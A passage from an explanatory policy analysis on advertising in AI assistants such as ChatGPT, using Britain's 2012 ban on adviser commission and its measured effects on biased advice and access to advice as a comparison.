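Case-by-case consent works for research projects, but ChatGPT chooses an ad in the time it takes to answer, so a trust for assistants would need standing rules, such as a ban on basing ads on earlier conversations. The trust could keep a person's history out of advertising, but the developer would still have the current conversation, which it needs to answer the question, and would still earn more when the user clicked an ad.

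### Britain's ban on commission for investment advice

The closest real test of banning payments that influence advice took place in British finance. Before 2013, companies that sold investments commonly paid commission to the advisers who recommended them. A typical fund that invested in shares charged 1.5% a year, and about a third of that went to the adviser. Clients didn't see a bill, but one with £10,000 invested paid the adviser £50 a year and one with £150,000 paid £750, so large investors in effect helped pay for advice to small ones.

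At the end of 2012 the regulator banned such commission on new advice and required advisers to charge their clients openly. It also raised the qualifications advisers needed, so the ban can't explain every later change.

#### The effect on biased advice

Recommendations changed quickly. Many funds are sold in several share classes, which hold the same investments but have different charges. Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review* (2014), written for the regulator, reports that the most expensive classes received 60% of the money individuals put into funds in January 2012 and 20% in May 2014. Sales of investment bonds, which had paid high commissions, fell. Cheap funds that track a market index sold better, and so did investment companies, which had never paid commission.

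Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Banks, which had sold many of the bonds, were leaving the advice business, and cheaper share classes had become easier to buy. But sales shifted abruptly around the date of the ban, which is good evidence that commission had been influencing advisers.

The ban did not remove every bias. Most advisers then charged a percentage of the money invested, often only if the client went ahead, which gave them a reason to recommend investing more. In 2013 the regulator found that many investment companies and advice firms had agreements that could have the same effect as commission. Clients may not have saved money overall, because products became cheaper but advice seems to have become more expensive.

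#### The effect on access to advice

Europe Economics separated people without advice into those who weren't thinking of investing, those who didn't want to pay the full price, and those who would pay but couldn't find an adviser. It thought the ban had probably enlarged the last two groups, but not by much. Advisers dropped about 310,000 clients as unprofitable in the year to early 2014 and gained 820,000. Only 1% of people who invested without advice gave an adviser's lack of interest as a reason.

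But the research firm Fundscape, which the same review cites, estimated that the share of British people using professional advice fell from 10–13% before the change to 7–10% after it. The gain of 820,000 clients doesn't contradict this, because many of them may have moved from another adviser.

The collapse in financial advice that some had feared did not happen. In 2020 the regulator, now called the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published its *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review*, which found that 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. The number of advisers had also risen slightly, from 35,000 in 2012 to 36,400 in 2019, according to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market*.

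However, advice remained a service mainly for wealthier people. The average client had more than £150,000 under advice. About 8.4 million people with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal help with investment decisions in the past year, and only 1.3% of adults had used an automated advice service. The FCA found that firms faced little competitive pressure to offer cheaper services. Steven Cameron of Aegon told Portfolio Adviser that the reforms had played a key role in "making the advice gap bigger". Aegon sells pensions, so it had an interest in that view. The FCA's figures can't show whether he was right, because they start in 2017, more than four years after the ban.

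#### How far the comparison goes

Commission rewarded the adviser for the recommendation itself, a practice that OpenAI's rule of answer independence already forbids in ChatGPT. The British evidence is therefore a strong argument for banning paid recommendations and sales commissions in assistants, as the Youth AI Privacy Act would do for minors, but a much weaker one for banning labelled ads.

The threat to access is also different. A human adviser spends hours on each client and has to charge a fee that a small investor may not think worthwhile. An average free ChatGPT user costs a few dollars a year, so a developer that lost its ad revenue would have much less money to replace per person. But British clients had money to invest, and cheaper products left them more to spend on fees, whereas a free ChatGPT user who has never bought anything from an ad would save nothing if the ads disappeared.

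British regulators could also see the results, because fund companies and platforms record what people buy and the charges they pay. There is no similar public record of what assistants recommend, so a regulator that banned paid influence on their answers would need to create one to find out whether the ban had worked.
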